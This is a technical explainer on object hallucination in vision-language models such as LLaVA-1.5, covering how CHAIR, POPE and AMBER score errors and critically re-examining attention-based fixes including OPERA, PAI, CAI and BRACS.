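# Do fixes to internal components of vision-language models reduce hallucination?

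## How vision-language models work and how their hallucinations are counted

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about what a camera shows. The models often report objects that are not in the image, an error researchers call object hallucination. A model may name an absent object in a description, or answer "yes" when a user asks whether the object is there.

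Retraining a model from scratch is expensive, so many research groups have tried to repair trained models by altering one internal part, and their papers report large drops in hallucination. To judge those reports, readers need to know what the parts do. They also need to know how the standard benchmarks turn a description into a hallucination score, because the score can fall for reasons unrelated to vision.

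### From a photograph to a word

A vision-language model such as LLaVA-1.5 might be given a photograph of a woman reading on a park bench, with a dog at her feet and a bicycle behind her. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's three modules: a vision encoder (CLIP-ViT-L-336px), a small projector and a language model (Vicuna).

The vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors. Software first resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, and the encoder divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches. The encoder's 24 layers, described in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), then mix information between patches. *X-LLaVA* (2024), in its recap of LLaVA-1.5, reports that the encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Any information the encoder has captured about the dog is spread across these numbers rather than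 stored in a vector labeled "dog".

Next, the projector converts each vector into one that the language model can take as input. The first LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), did this with a single matrix multiplication, H = W·Z, where Z holds the encoder's vectors, W is a learned matrix and H is the result. LLaVA-1.5 uses two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them. The resulting 576 vectors, called image tokens, are each as long as the vectors that stand for words (5,120 numbers in the configuration *X-LLaVA* describes). They join the tokens of the user's request in one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in the newer Qwen2.5-VL, where the image vectors enter the language model's context like any other token embeddings.

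Vicuna's 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers. Each layer holds one vector per token, the token's hidden state, and updates it in two steps. In the first step, attention heads gather information from earlier tokens. A head compares a query vector q from the current token with a key vector k(j) from each token j up to that point, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

weight(j) = exp(q·k(j)/√d) / Σ exp(q·k(i)/√d)

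Here d is the length of the vectors, and the sum runs over all the tokens i that the head can reach. The head then blends information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. When the model is about to write "dog", some heads should ideally put high weight on the image tokens from the area at the woman's feet, where the dog is. In the second step, a feed-forward network transforms each token's hidden state separately. This network can introduce associations from training, such as the one between dogs and frisbees.

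Both steps add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

This additive design makes many repairs to a trained model possible. A researcher can shrink one head's contribution or subtract a chosen vector, and the rest of the network still runs.

After the last layer, an output matrix turns the hidden state of the latest token into logits, one score z(w) for every token w in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

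p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the caption ends. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) say that hallucination arises when the next-token distribution gives high probability to objects that the image does not support.

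### Where errors can enter

An image encoder can lose details needed to answer a question about the image. CLIP learned by matching pictures with captions, and *From Pixels to Words* (2026) argues that encoders of this kind keep high-level meaning but discard texture, local geometry and fine spatial structure. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested CLIP without a language model attached. They gave it pairs of sentences such as "There is a dog in the image", one naming an object in the image and the other an absent object, and measured how often it matched the image to the correct sentence. CLIP was correct 83.33% of the time when the absent objects were random, but only about 60% of the time when the sentences concerned attributes or relations.

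Low input resolution also contributes to hallucination. Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated markedly less when they raised the input to 448 by 448 pixels. They attribute this to training captions that mention details too small for the encoder to resolve, so the model learns to state things it has no evidence for. On POPE, a yes/no benchmark described below, the 13-billion-parameter model gained half a point or less, so the improvement they describe must be mostly in longer descriptions.

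The projector could lose information or pass it on in a form the language model can't use well. Jing and colleagues tested for loss by training simple classifiers on the vectors from before and after the projector of LLaVA-13B. Accuracy fell from 71.97% to 70.83% on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, and by less than one point on two smaller datasets, so almost all the content survives. They also compared the projected vectors with the word vectors of matching captions and found cosine similarities between 0.03 and 0.06, where 1 would mean the same direction. They take this as a sign of poor alignment, but it is weak evidence of a fault, because the language model was trained on these projected vectors and may use them well even though they don't resemble word vectors.

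To test the language model, Jing and colleagues replaced the picture with a written list of the objects in it. The Vicuna from LLaVA-13B then answered at least 99.33% of POPE questions correctly, against 84.33% to 91.33% for the full model with the picture. They conclude that hallucination comes mainly from the encoder or the projector, but the experiment does not quite establish this. With a list, the language model only has to find a word, whereas with a picture it has to extract the object from 576 unlabelled vectors, and not managing to do so would be a failure of the language model. On questions about absent objects that usually accompany the ones in the picture, the CLIP encoder by itself scored 86.00% and LLaVA-13B scored 84.33%. This gap of under two points is weak evidence because the two tasks differ in format, but it is consistent with a loss after the encoder.

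Attention is one place where such a loss could occur. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that visual information reaches the words of a caption mostly through the middle layers. In those layers, the model attends more to the image when generating words for real objects than for hallucinated ones. This is a correlation, so low attention may cause the hallucination, or it may result from the object's absence from the image.

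The other suspected cause is the language prior, which is what the model has learned from text about which words tend to go together. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, studied it in an earlier generation of captioning networks. One network described "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" where there was no fork. A classifier that used only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a language model that used only the preceding words predicted fork first. The networks that hallucinated more tended to make errors like the language model's. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found a similar pattern in four LVLMs. On average, between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects in an image were among the ten most frequent objects in COCO, the collection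 of labelled everyday photographs from which much of the training data came.

Decoding can introduce errors even when the model's probabilities for the next word are acceptable. If "leash" has a probability of 60% and "frisbee" 10%, sampling will sometimes pick "frisbee", and every later word then builds on that mistake. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) lists position in the text as a main factor in hallucination, along with co-occurrence and the model's uncertainty. Position also strongly affects measurement, as the scores below show.

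### Component and architecture

A component-level fix changes one part or step of a finished model without changing its overall design. Examples include damping certain attention heads, subtracting a vector from the hidden states, and adjusting the logits before the model chooses a word. An architecture-level change uses different main parts or connects them differently. For example, Qwen3-VL still has an encoder, a projector and a language model, but it also feeds visual tokens from several encoder layers into corresponding layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

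Researchers define "component" and "architecture" differently. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, count changes to decoding as component-level and the quality of training data as part of the architecture. Jing and colleagues use "component" for a whole module, and they fix a faulty vision encoder by training it further. A gain that one paper attributes to "architecture" may therefore come from better data.

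*From Pixels to Words* reports that existing models, including the Qwen-VL and InternVL series, largely follow the pipeline of encoder, projector and language model that LLaVA made standard. Results from LLaVA-1.5 therefore concern a design still in use, though that model's encoder and language model date from 2023 or earlier.

### Scoring captions: CHAIR and object recall

The oldest of the common measures is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues proposed in 2018. It comes in two versions:

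CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIRi = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

A program splits each caption into words, makes them singular and looks them up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It treats "hot dog" as one object so that it doesn't count a dog. It then compares the objects it finds with those known to be in the image. Rohrbach and colleagues took the known objects from both COCO's object labels and captions written by people, because with either source alone, the program marked correct mentions as hallucinations. COCO's labels include dining tables but not coffee tables, and people leave out much of what is in a scene.

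CHAIR checks only for the 80 object types that COCO labels. If a caption of the park photograph invents a fountain, CHAIR does not count it as a hallucination, because "fountain" is not one of those types. It also does not count errors such as giving the dog the wrong colour or putting the woman on the grass.

A second weakness is that the scores depend on caption length. Suppose that each object a model names has a 5% chance of being absent, independently of the others. A caption with three objects then has a 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, chance of containing an error. With ten objects, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, so CHAIRs nearly triples while the error rate per object stays the same. CHAIRi would not change with length under this assumption, but errors are not spread evenly. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that hallucinated objects in four models' answers were concentrated in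 the middle and later parts. Cutting a caption short therefore removes the part with the most errors, which lowers both scores.

Li and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by comparing two nearly synonymous prompts, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". With the second prompt, the original LLaVA wrote captions about 40% longer, and its CHAIRs rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Another model, mPLUG-Owl, wrote captions nearly three times as long, and its CHAIRs rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. These differences, which involved no change to the networks, are as large as many improvements that researchers would publish.

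Object recall supplies what CHAIR leaves out:

object recall = objects in the image that the caption mentions / objects in the image

*Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports it alongside CHAIR to check that a drop in hallucination does not come from leaving out image content.

The park photograph shows why the pair belongs together. Suppose it contains eight objects from COCO's categories: a person, dog, bench, bicycle, book, backpack, bottle and umbrella. One caption names seven of them and adds a frisbee and a handbag that are not there. A shorter caption names only the person, dog, bench and bicycle.

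| | Longer caption | Shorter caption |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects named | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Absent objects named | 2 | 0 |
| CHAIRi | 2/9 = 22% | 0/4 = 0% |
| Counts as a hallucinated caption in CHAIRs | yes | no |
| Object recall | 7/8 = 88% | 4/8 = 50% |

CHAIR gives the shorter caption a perfect score. But that caption could be the longer one cut off after its first sentence, written by the same model from the same hidden states. In that case, the score improves even though the model perceives the image no better. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) call this risk suppression, meaning that the model makes fewer false claims about the image because it makes fewer claims overall.

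Saying less can still be a reasonable aim. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which some visually impaired users of automatic captions preferred a correct caption to a complete one. But a user can get a shorter caption by asking for one sentence, without altering the network.

### Asking directly: POPE

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid the problem of length. It consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?". They took 500 COCO images with more than three labelled objects each and wrote six questions per image, three about present objects and three about absent ones. The absent objects come from three different procedures, which give the benchmark its three splits:

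- In the random split, the absent objects are a random choice.
- For the popular split, they are the most frequent objects in the whole dataset that the image lacks.
- The adversarial split takes the absent objects that most often occur together with the ones in the image. For a picture of a laptop, that might be a mouse.

The adversarial split is usually the hardest, as one would expect if models lean on co-occurrence. InstructBLIP, an LVLM from 2023, scored 89.3 on the random split, 83.5 on the popular and 78.5 on the adversarial. These are F1 scores, which combine two quantities:

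precision = correct "yes" answers / all "yes" answers

recall = correct "yes" answers / all questions about present objects

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall in this sense is about questions, and it differs from the object recall of a caption.

On POPE, a model that always answers "yes" gets half the questions right, has a recall of 100% and reaches an F1 of 66.7. MultiModal-GPT, one of the first models that Li and colleagues tested, almost always answered "yes", and the original LLaVA did so on at least 95% of the questions. Any change that makes "no" more likely on every question will raise such a model's accuracy, even if the change has nothing to do with the picture. Li and colleagues therefore also report the share of "yes" answers, and a test of a fix needs to report it before and after the fix.

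LLaVA's habit of answering "yes" to nearly everything also weakens one of their arguments for the benchmark. They put POPE to LLaVA with four question templates and got F1 scores between 66.7 and 68.7, far steadier than CHAIRi, which ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% under four caption prompts. But with so many "yes" answers, LLaVA's F1 could vary little. Their check on whether models' answers match their captions is more convincing. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects for which it had answered "no", and MiniGPT-4's mentioned five of 1,445.

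Label errors add noise to POPE scores. *RePOPE* (2025) re-annotated the benchmark's images and found mistakes in COCO's labels that were unevenly distributed across the splits. Correcting the labels notably changed the ranking of models. Small differences between two methods on POPE are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### A wider net: AMBER

AMBER, which Wang and colleagues released in 2023, covers both kinds of task and more kinds of error. It has 1,004 images and annotations for 337 object types, over four times as many as COCO. For the captioning part, the model receives the prompt "Describe this image." and a program compares the nouns in its answer with the annotations. Four scores result, each an average over all answers:

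CHAIR = 1 − (named objects that are present / all named objects)

Cover = named objects that are present / all annotated objects in the image

Hal = answers with at least one hallucinated object / all answers

Cog = named objects from a list of likely hallucinations / all named objects

Cover corresponds to object recall, and Hal to CHAIRs. For Cog, the annotators listed objects that a model might well hallucinate in each image.

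The second part consists of yes/no questions: 4,924 about whether an object exists, 7,628 about attributes (state, number and action) and 1,664 about whether two objects touch. The correct answer to every existence question is "no", so a higher score on these questions alone cannot show whether a model's vision has improved or it just answers "no" more often.

The AMBER Score equals ½ × (1 − CHAIR + F1), where F1 is calculated from the yes/no questions with "no" as the positive class. The score leaves out Cover, so a method that halves the length of descriptions can raise its score by lowering CHAIR, without being penalized for the objects it no longer mentions.

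Wang and colleagues cut answers off at different lengths and found that Cover and Hal rose together as the text grew. The choice of score can also reverse the ranking of two models they tested. Absent objects made up a smaller share of those GPT-4V named than of those Qwen-VL named (CHAIR 4.6% against 5.5%), and GPT-4V covered far more of the image (67.1% against 49.4%). But GPT-4V did worse on Hal (30.7% against 23.6%) because its fuller descriptions gave it more chances to make at least one mistake.

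### What a fair test holds constant

All of these scores can change even when the model uses the image in the same way. A fair test of a component-level fix compares the altered model with the original, and either holds each of the following constant or reports it.

The decoding rule is the first thing to check when comparing a fix with a baseline. If the baseline samples words at random and the fix happens to favour the most probable ones, the comparison can't separate that effect from anything else the fix does. A fix that works under sampling should therefore also be compared with a greedy baseline, which always picks the most probable next word. Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding to evaluate LLaVA-1.5 so that others could reproduce the results. The choice matters even among rules that don't sample. When Rohrbach and colleagues had one of their captioning networks track five candidate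 sentences instead of one, CHAIRs rose from 10.8% to 12.2%.

Caption length also needs to be controlled. Both models should get the same prompt and the same cap on output length, and the paper should report how long their captions were. If the altered model writes shorter captions, a researcher can cut the baseline's captions to the same length and score them again. If the gap in hallucination scores then closes, the fix reduced hallucination only by shortening the captions.

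Evaluations need to report object recall alongside CHAIR, and Cover alongside Hal, as Fazli and colleagues do. A fix succeeds if it lowers the hallucination rate while recall stays equal or rises. Keeping the length of responses equal does not guarantee that recall holds, since a model can fill the space with remarks about mood and lighting instead of naming objects.

A fix may reduce hallucination but damage abilities that hallucination benchmarks don't measure, such as reading diagrams. Fazli and colleagues therefore also test on MMStar, a benchmark of perception, reasoning, science and mathematics questions that can't be answered without the image.

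The last control tests whether the choice of component matters. Suppose a researcher identifies 20 attention heads as the source of hallucination, damps them, and CHAIRs drops by ten points. Damping any 20 heads might do the same by making the model terser. The random-component control applies the same change, at the same strength, to 20 randomly chosen heads, and repeats this for several draws because one draw may include an important head. If damping random heads lowers CHAIRs as much, the drop is not evidence that the researcher found the source of hallucination. Fixes that act on other parts can be tested in a similar way. Bendre and colleagues, who study corrections to the logits, replace the correction with random noise of matching size. A correction that carries real information about which objects are absent should reduce hallucination more than the noise does.

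## Steering attention towards the image

Many component-level fixes act on attention because researchers suspect that, as a caption grows, the model relies more on the words it has already written and less on the image. If so, shifting attention back to the image tokens should reduce hallucination without retraining. OPERA, PAI and AGLA are early methods built on this idea, with original results from 2023 and 2024. Several later studies have tested both the methods and the suspicion behind them.

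### Why researchers suspected neglect of the image

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, took captions in which a model had named an absent object. They removed the image, kept the text up to the hallucinated word and let the model continue. It often produced the same word. They call this "text inertia", and in tests on three models it accounted for a substantial share of hallucinations. They also found that LLaVA's 576 image tokens receive little of the model's attention, even though they far outnumber the tokens in the user's request.

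The experiment shows that text alone can produce some hallucinations. But text alone will also produce many correct words, such as "table" after "a plate of food on a", so text inertia is not in itself a sign of a fault.

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *OPERA*, noticed that some generated tokens with little meaning, such as full stops and quotation marks, attract strong attention from every token that follows. They think that the model uses these "summary tokens" to store the gist of the text so far, and that later words then depend on the summary instead of the image. Hallucinations often began within ten tokens of a summary token, and the parts of a caption that came after more summary tokens had higher CHAIR scores. Both findings have a simpler explanation. Every sentence ends in a full stop, so many words fall within ten tokens of one by chance, and hallucinations are concentrated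 in the middle and later parts of answers anyway.

Other groups compared attention to text with attention to the image. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, found that the 20 attention heads that contribute most to hallucinated words in LLaVA-1.5 give text 5.1 times as much attention as the image, compared with 1.5 times for the 20 heads that contribute least. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* reports that hallucinations are frequent when visual attention contributes little relative to textual attention.

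### OPERA: penalizing over-trusted tokens

OPERA changes how the model chooses words without changing the network's internal calculations. It builds on beam search, a decoding rule that extends several candidate texts (here five) in parallel and keeps those with the highest total scores.

At each step, OPERA looks at a window of recently generated tokens, leaving out the image and the prompt. For each pair of tokens in the window, it takes the largest attention weight that any head gives from the later token i to the earlier token j, rescales these weights, and multiplies them by a constant σ = 50. It then multiplies together all the values that point back to the same token j:

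score(j) = Π σ·weight(i, j), over all tokens i from j to the latest

The largest score in the window becomes the penalty φ, which OPERA subtracts from the candidate word's logit:

new logit = old logit − α·φ, with α = 1

Multiplying the scaled attention weights makes the penalty sensitive to sustained attention. If five tokens each give a full stop a weight of 0.04, the score is (50 × 0.04)⁵ = 32. With weights of 0.01, the score is (50 × 0.01)⁵ ≈ 0.03, which has almost no effect.

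The pattern becomes visible only after several more words. By then, every candidate text may contain the hallucination, so OPERA can also roll back. If the highest score falls on the same token for at least 15 recent steps, the program returns to that token, rules out the word it chose next and tries another.

Huang and colleagues tested OPERA on 500 COCO images with captions of up to 512 tokens. The table gives CHAIRs in percent for the 7-billion-parameter versions of four models.

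| Decoding | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 58.8 | 31.8 | 45.0 | 55.8 |
| Beam search | 55.6 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| OPERA | 46.4 | 26.2 | 44.6 | 36.2 |

Beam search is the right baseline for OPERA, and OPERA improves on it by about 4 to 14 points. But on LLaVA-1.5, switching from beam search to greedy decoding gives nearly the same result. The remaining difference of 0.4 points is well within chance, since a rate near 45% measured on 500 captions has a standard error of about 2 points. The LLaVA-1.5 result also depends on how many candidate words OPERA considers per beam. With eight instead of five, CHAIRs is 49.0%, no better than plain beam search.

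On POPE, most of OPERA's improvement over greedy decoding comes from beam search. LLaVA-1.5's average F1 is 82.2 with greedy decoding, 84.9 with beam search and 85.4 with OPERA. Huang and colleagues expected OPERA to help little on POPE because one-sentence answers are too short for summary tokens to build up.

They also noticed that OPERA shortens the output slightly, and suggest that the missing text is mostly hallucinated. Object recall would test this, but their CHAIR results don't include it. The large gain on Shikra does appear reproducible, since Sun and colleagues measured 38.2% with OPERA against 55.4% with greedy decoding.

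### PAI: amplifying attention to image tokens

PAI ("Pay Attention to Image"), the method of Liu, Zheng and Chen, intervenes inside the attention heads. Before the softmax function turns a head's raw scores into weights, PAI raises the score s(j) of every image token j:

new s(j) = s(j) + α·|s(j)|

The other scores stay the same, so after the softmax the image tokens have a larger share of the attention. The method skips the earliest layers and sets α to 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.6 for Shikra and 0.2 for MiniGPT-4, which has only 32 image tokens.

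Liu, Zheng and Chen intend this to strengthen the model's existing preferences, with a smaller boost where attention is low. The formula does that only for positive scores. Suppose two image tokens have scores of −4 and −6. With α = 0.5 they become −2 and −3, so the less relevant token gets the larger boost. The first token's weight falls from e² ≈ 7.4 times the second's to e ≈ 2.7 times.

Negative scores seem to be common. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026) used a threshold of −5 for the average image score in LLaVA-1.5. On difficult POPE questions, the average was below −5 in about 84% of the layers they steered. PAI may therefore make the model attend more to the image as a whole while reducing the differences in attention between its parts.

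PAI's second step runs the model again without the image and penalizes words that are likely from the text alone:

p(new) = γ·p(with image) − (γ − 1)·p(without image), with γ = 1.1

If "dog" and "frisbee" each have a probability of 0.30 with the image, but "dog" has 0.05 and "frisbee" has 0.40 without it, their new values are 0.325 and 0.29, so "dog" now ranks higher. This step is a form of contrastive decoding, which has its own section below.

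Liu, Zheng and Chen compared PAI with the unchanged model under three decoding rules, again on 500 COCO images with a cap of 512 tokens. For LLaVA-1.5, CHAIRs fell from 46.6% to 24.8% with greedy decoding and from 46.4% to 21.8% with beam search. Under nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable words, it fell from 58.2% to 43.4%. Each comparison used the same decoding rule with and without PAI, so decoding does not explain these reductions.

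The results for different values of α suggest another explanation. The F1 in the table below is for the objects named in captions, not for yes/no answers. The last column roughly estimates object recall from F1, taking 1 − CHAIRi as precision.

| α (LLaVA-1.5, greedy) | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | F1 | Estimated object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 46.2% | 13.8% | 75.9 | 68% |
| 0.4 | 42.4% | 12.4% | 76.9 | 69% |
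| 0.5 | 24.6% | 6.8% | 74.7 | 62% |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 62.6 | 47% |

At α = 0.4, the model hallucinates slightly less and names as many real objects as before. The large drop in CHAIRs comes between 0.4 and 0.5, where estimated recall also falls. At 0.6, the model omits more than half of the objects in the image, and at 0.7, its answers were so unbalanced that Liu, Zheng and Chen stopped the experiment. At least part of PAI's headline gain therefore comes from captions that mention fewer objects.

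*Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* shows the same sharp change with its own attention fix. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRs was 41.6% at a strength of 0.4, 25.0% at 0.5 and 1.0% at 0.6, but at 0.6 F1 had fallen from 76.7 to 49.3. On AMBER, the paper reports that PAI lowered the share of answers with a hallucination from 35.4% to 24.4%, and that the paper's own method lowered it to 20.2%. The comparison leaves out Cover, so the descriptions may also have mentioned fewer real objects.

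Two later reruns found much smaller gains. Jana and colleagues used the recommended α and γ with a cap of 140 tokens. With greedy decoding, PAI lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 47.8% to 44.3%, but object recall also fell, from 78.9% to 75.0%. With beam search, CHAIRs fell from 50.8% to 48.2%. On Qwen-VL-Chat, PAI raised CHAIRs from 46.6% to 49.0% under greedy decoding. In *See Only When Needed*, Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured a drop in CHAIRs from 56.6% to 54.0% on LLaVA-1.5, and to 54.8% when they used the attention step alone.

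The lower cap on length is unlikely to explain the difference, because the unchanged model scores about the same under both caps. More likely, α = 0.5 lies on the steep part of the curve, where a small difference in the code or the choice of layers could change the result by many points. Whatever the reason, the original halving of CHAIRs is not a dependable estimate of PAI's effect.

### AGLA: combining two views of the image

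AGLA (Assembly of Global and Local Attention) is based on the idea that models attend to the image as a whole and miss the details relevant to the question. It changes the image and the logits rather than the model's attention. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a matching step that finds the parts of the image related to the prompt. AGLA then masks the rest to produce a second version of the image. For the question "Is there a dog in the image?", the masked version of the park photograph might keep the area around the woman's feet and hide the bicycle.

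AGLA runs the model on the original image, which supplies the overall scene, and on a masked version, which supplies local detail, then combines the two sets of logits before choosing the next word. PAI also runs the model twice, but its second run has no image and is used to identify words to penalize. The AGLA paper reports significantly less object hallucination on both yes/no and captioning benchmarks. The section on six retested methods covers whether this holds on unchanged models.

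### Does low image attention mark a hallucination?

If neglect of the image causes hallucination, a model should attend less to the image when it names an absent object. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, tested this by measuring the share of attention that goes to the image in the layers where that share is highest, roughly layers 20 to 27 of the 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The share was nearly the same for real and hallucinated objects, with no statistically significant difference. The result was the same in LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and the newer Qwen2-VL-7B. The share was lower for words that don't name objects.

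This seems to contradict *Devils in Middle Layers*, which found more attention to the image for real objects than for hallucinated ones. It also seems to contradict Jana and colleagues, who sorted about 3,000 object words from 500 LLaVA-1.5-7B captions into nine equal groups by image attention. About 28% of the words in the lowest group were hallucinated, compared with 9% to 12% in the groups with more attention. But the three studies measured different things.

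| Study | Measure (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Devils in Middle Layers* | Image's share of attention, summed over layers 5–18 | 1.70 for real objects, 1.25 for hallucinated ones |
| *Same Attention, Different Truths* | Image's share of attention in layers 20–27 | No significant difference |
| Jana and colleagues | Average raw score of image tokens, before the softmax | More hallucinations where the score is lowest |

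The first two results concern different layers and can both be true. The difference in *Devils in Middle Layers* is between averages of about 12% and 9% of attention per layer across its 14 layers. In Shikra, the difference also appears in layers 3 to 13, while Wang and colleagues looked at layers 19 to 29. According to *Devils in Middle Layers*, visual information flows into the word the model is forming in the earlier range, and the model interprets that information in the later range. A model could therefore gather too little evidence in the first stage and still attend strongly to the image in the second.

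The difference in the earlier layers is also too small to identify individual hallucinations reliably. *Devils in Middle Layers* tested image attention as a detector and got an AUROC of 0.75 on LLaVA-1.5-13B and 0.68 on Shikra. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real object scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so chance is 0.5.

Jana and colleagues' result differs because the softmax output depends only on the differences between scores. If the image tokens score −5 and the text tokens −3, and all the scores fall by one, the image keeps the same share of attention although its raw score is lower. Raw scores can therefore differ between real and hallucinated objects even where the shares are equal. The two measures can also differ because one image token with a very high score can take a large share of the attention but hardly affects the average raw score over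 576 tokens.

The image's share of attention tends to fall as a caption grows, because attention is divided among more words, and hallucinations are more frequent late in a caption. Some of the difference in *Devils in Middle Layers* could therefore come from position. Raw scores avoid this problem because they aren't shares of a fixed total. But Jana and colleagues' measure covers only image tokens, so a low value could mean that the model's scores are low in general, not just for the image.

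Different measurements thus explain most of the disagreement, and low image attention in some layers does accompany hallucination. It is less clear whether low attention causes hallucination. Jana and colleagues raised the image scores from different starting layers. When they started at layer 12, accuracy on the adversarial split of POPE was 83.7%, about the same as the unchanged model's. When they started at layer 6, which covers nearly all the layers where *Devils in Middle Layers* found a deficit, accuracy fell to 73.5%. If a shortage of attention in those layers were the main problem, adding attention there should not reduce accuracy this much, although POPE's yes/no questions may not behave like captions.

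Which parts of the image the model attends to may matter more than how much attention it gives the image overall. Wang and colleagues applied the "logit lens", which passes a hidden state from the middle of the network through the output matrix to see which word it resembles. When the model named an object that was really in the image, the regions with the most attention usually decoded to that object's name, but when it hallucinated an object, they decoded to something else.

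*Same Attention, Different Truths* then masked those regions and found two kinds of hallucination. In one example, the model mistook the folds of someone's clothes for a handbag, and masking the region removed the handbag from the caption. In another, the model added a microwave to its caption of a kitchen while attending to a region that decoded correctly as "vent". Masking that region did not help, because the microwave came from the language prior. More attention to the image would not obviously fix either error, because it would strengthen misleading evidence in the first case, and in the second the model already attends to the region and reads it correctly.

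Two other findings also suggest that models don't simply need more visual input. *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) reports that hallucination can result from too much focus on either the image or the text. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) reduced hallucination by removing about 1.5% of the image tokens, or roughly nine of LLaVA-1.5's 576.

### Intervening only when needed

Two methods from 2026 respond to the problem of boosting the image indiscriminately. Lei and colleagues' context-aware attention intervention (CAI) tries to select both the moment and the image region. For each region i, it compares the region's vector with the hidden state of the current token at the bottom of the network and passes the cosine similarity through a sigmoid function, which gives a weight w(i). It then changes the attention scores much as PAI does, with this weight in place of the fixed α:

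new s(i) = s(i) + w(i)·|s(i)|

CAI makes this change only in the last few layers, and only if the model appears uncertain. To measure uncertainty, it converts the previous layer's hidden state into word probabilities p and calculates their entropy, −Σ p·log p, which is near zero when one word has almost all the probability. An optional last step applies the same kind of contrastive decoding as PAI.

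CAI probably distinguishes between regions less than its description suggests. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the sigmoid can only give weights between 0.27 and 0.73. If the similarities are as small as the 0.03 to 0.06 that Jing and colleagues measured between image vectors and matching captions, every region gets a weight of about 0.51, almost the same as PAI's α for LLaVA-1.5. CAI would then differ from PAI mainly in when it acts.

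On LLaVA-1.5 with a cap of 128 tokens, the full method lowered CHAIRs from 56.6% to 39.6%, and the attention step alone lowered it to 43.6%. On InstructBLIP, the full method lowered CHAIRs only from 54.2% to 52.8%. Lei and colleagues' CHAIR comparison does not include object recall.

The LLaVA-1.5 baseline of 56.6% suggests that Lei and colleagues compared CAI with a model that samples its words. Jana and colleagues obtained exactly this figure with nucleus sampling, while the other studies' greedy baselines for this model lie between 45% and 53%. The POPE results are consistent with this explanation. On the adversarial split, Lei and colleagues' unchanged LLaVA-1.5 answered 75.9% of the questions correctly, and CAI raised this to 82.8%. Jana and colleagues' unchanged LLaVA-1.5 reached 83.6% with greedy decoding. Prompts may differ between the studies, but greedy decoding alone could produce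 much of CAI's apparent gain.

The entropy test can also miss hallucinations when the model is confident. In one of Lei and colleagues' examples, the model confidently named a plane that was not in the image, so CAI did not intervene.

The method of Jana and colleagues, called BRACS, changes the hidden state instead of the attention scores. It uses the average raw image score h described above, which is a linear function of the hidden state x, so h = g·x for a vector g that the program can calculate directly. If h is below a threshold τ, BRACS adds the smallest vector θ that raises it to τ:

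θ = (τ − h)·g / ‖g‖²

BRACS leaves the hidden state unchanged if h is at or above τ. Otherwise, the size of the correction depends on how far h falls below τ. In LLaVA-1.5, BRACS acts on layers 12 to 27.

Jana and colleagues tested BRACS under matching decoding rules and reported recall. With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs fell from 47.8% to 40.0% and CHAIRi from 13.0% to 10.9%, while recall fell only from 78.9% to 77.3%. On Qwen-VL-Chat, CHAIRs fell from 46.6% to 40.8% and recall rose from 75.6% to 77.4%. Of the methods in this section, BRACS has the best evidence that the reduction in hallucination does not come from less detailed captions.

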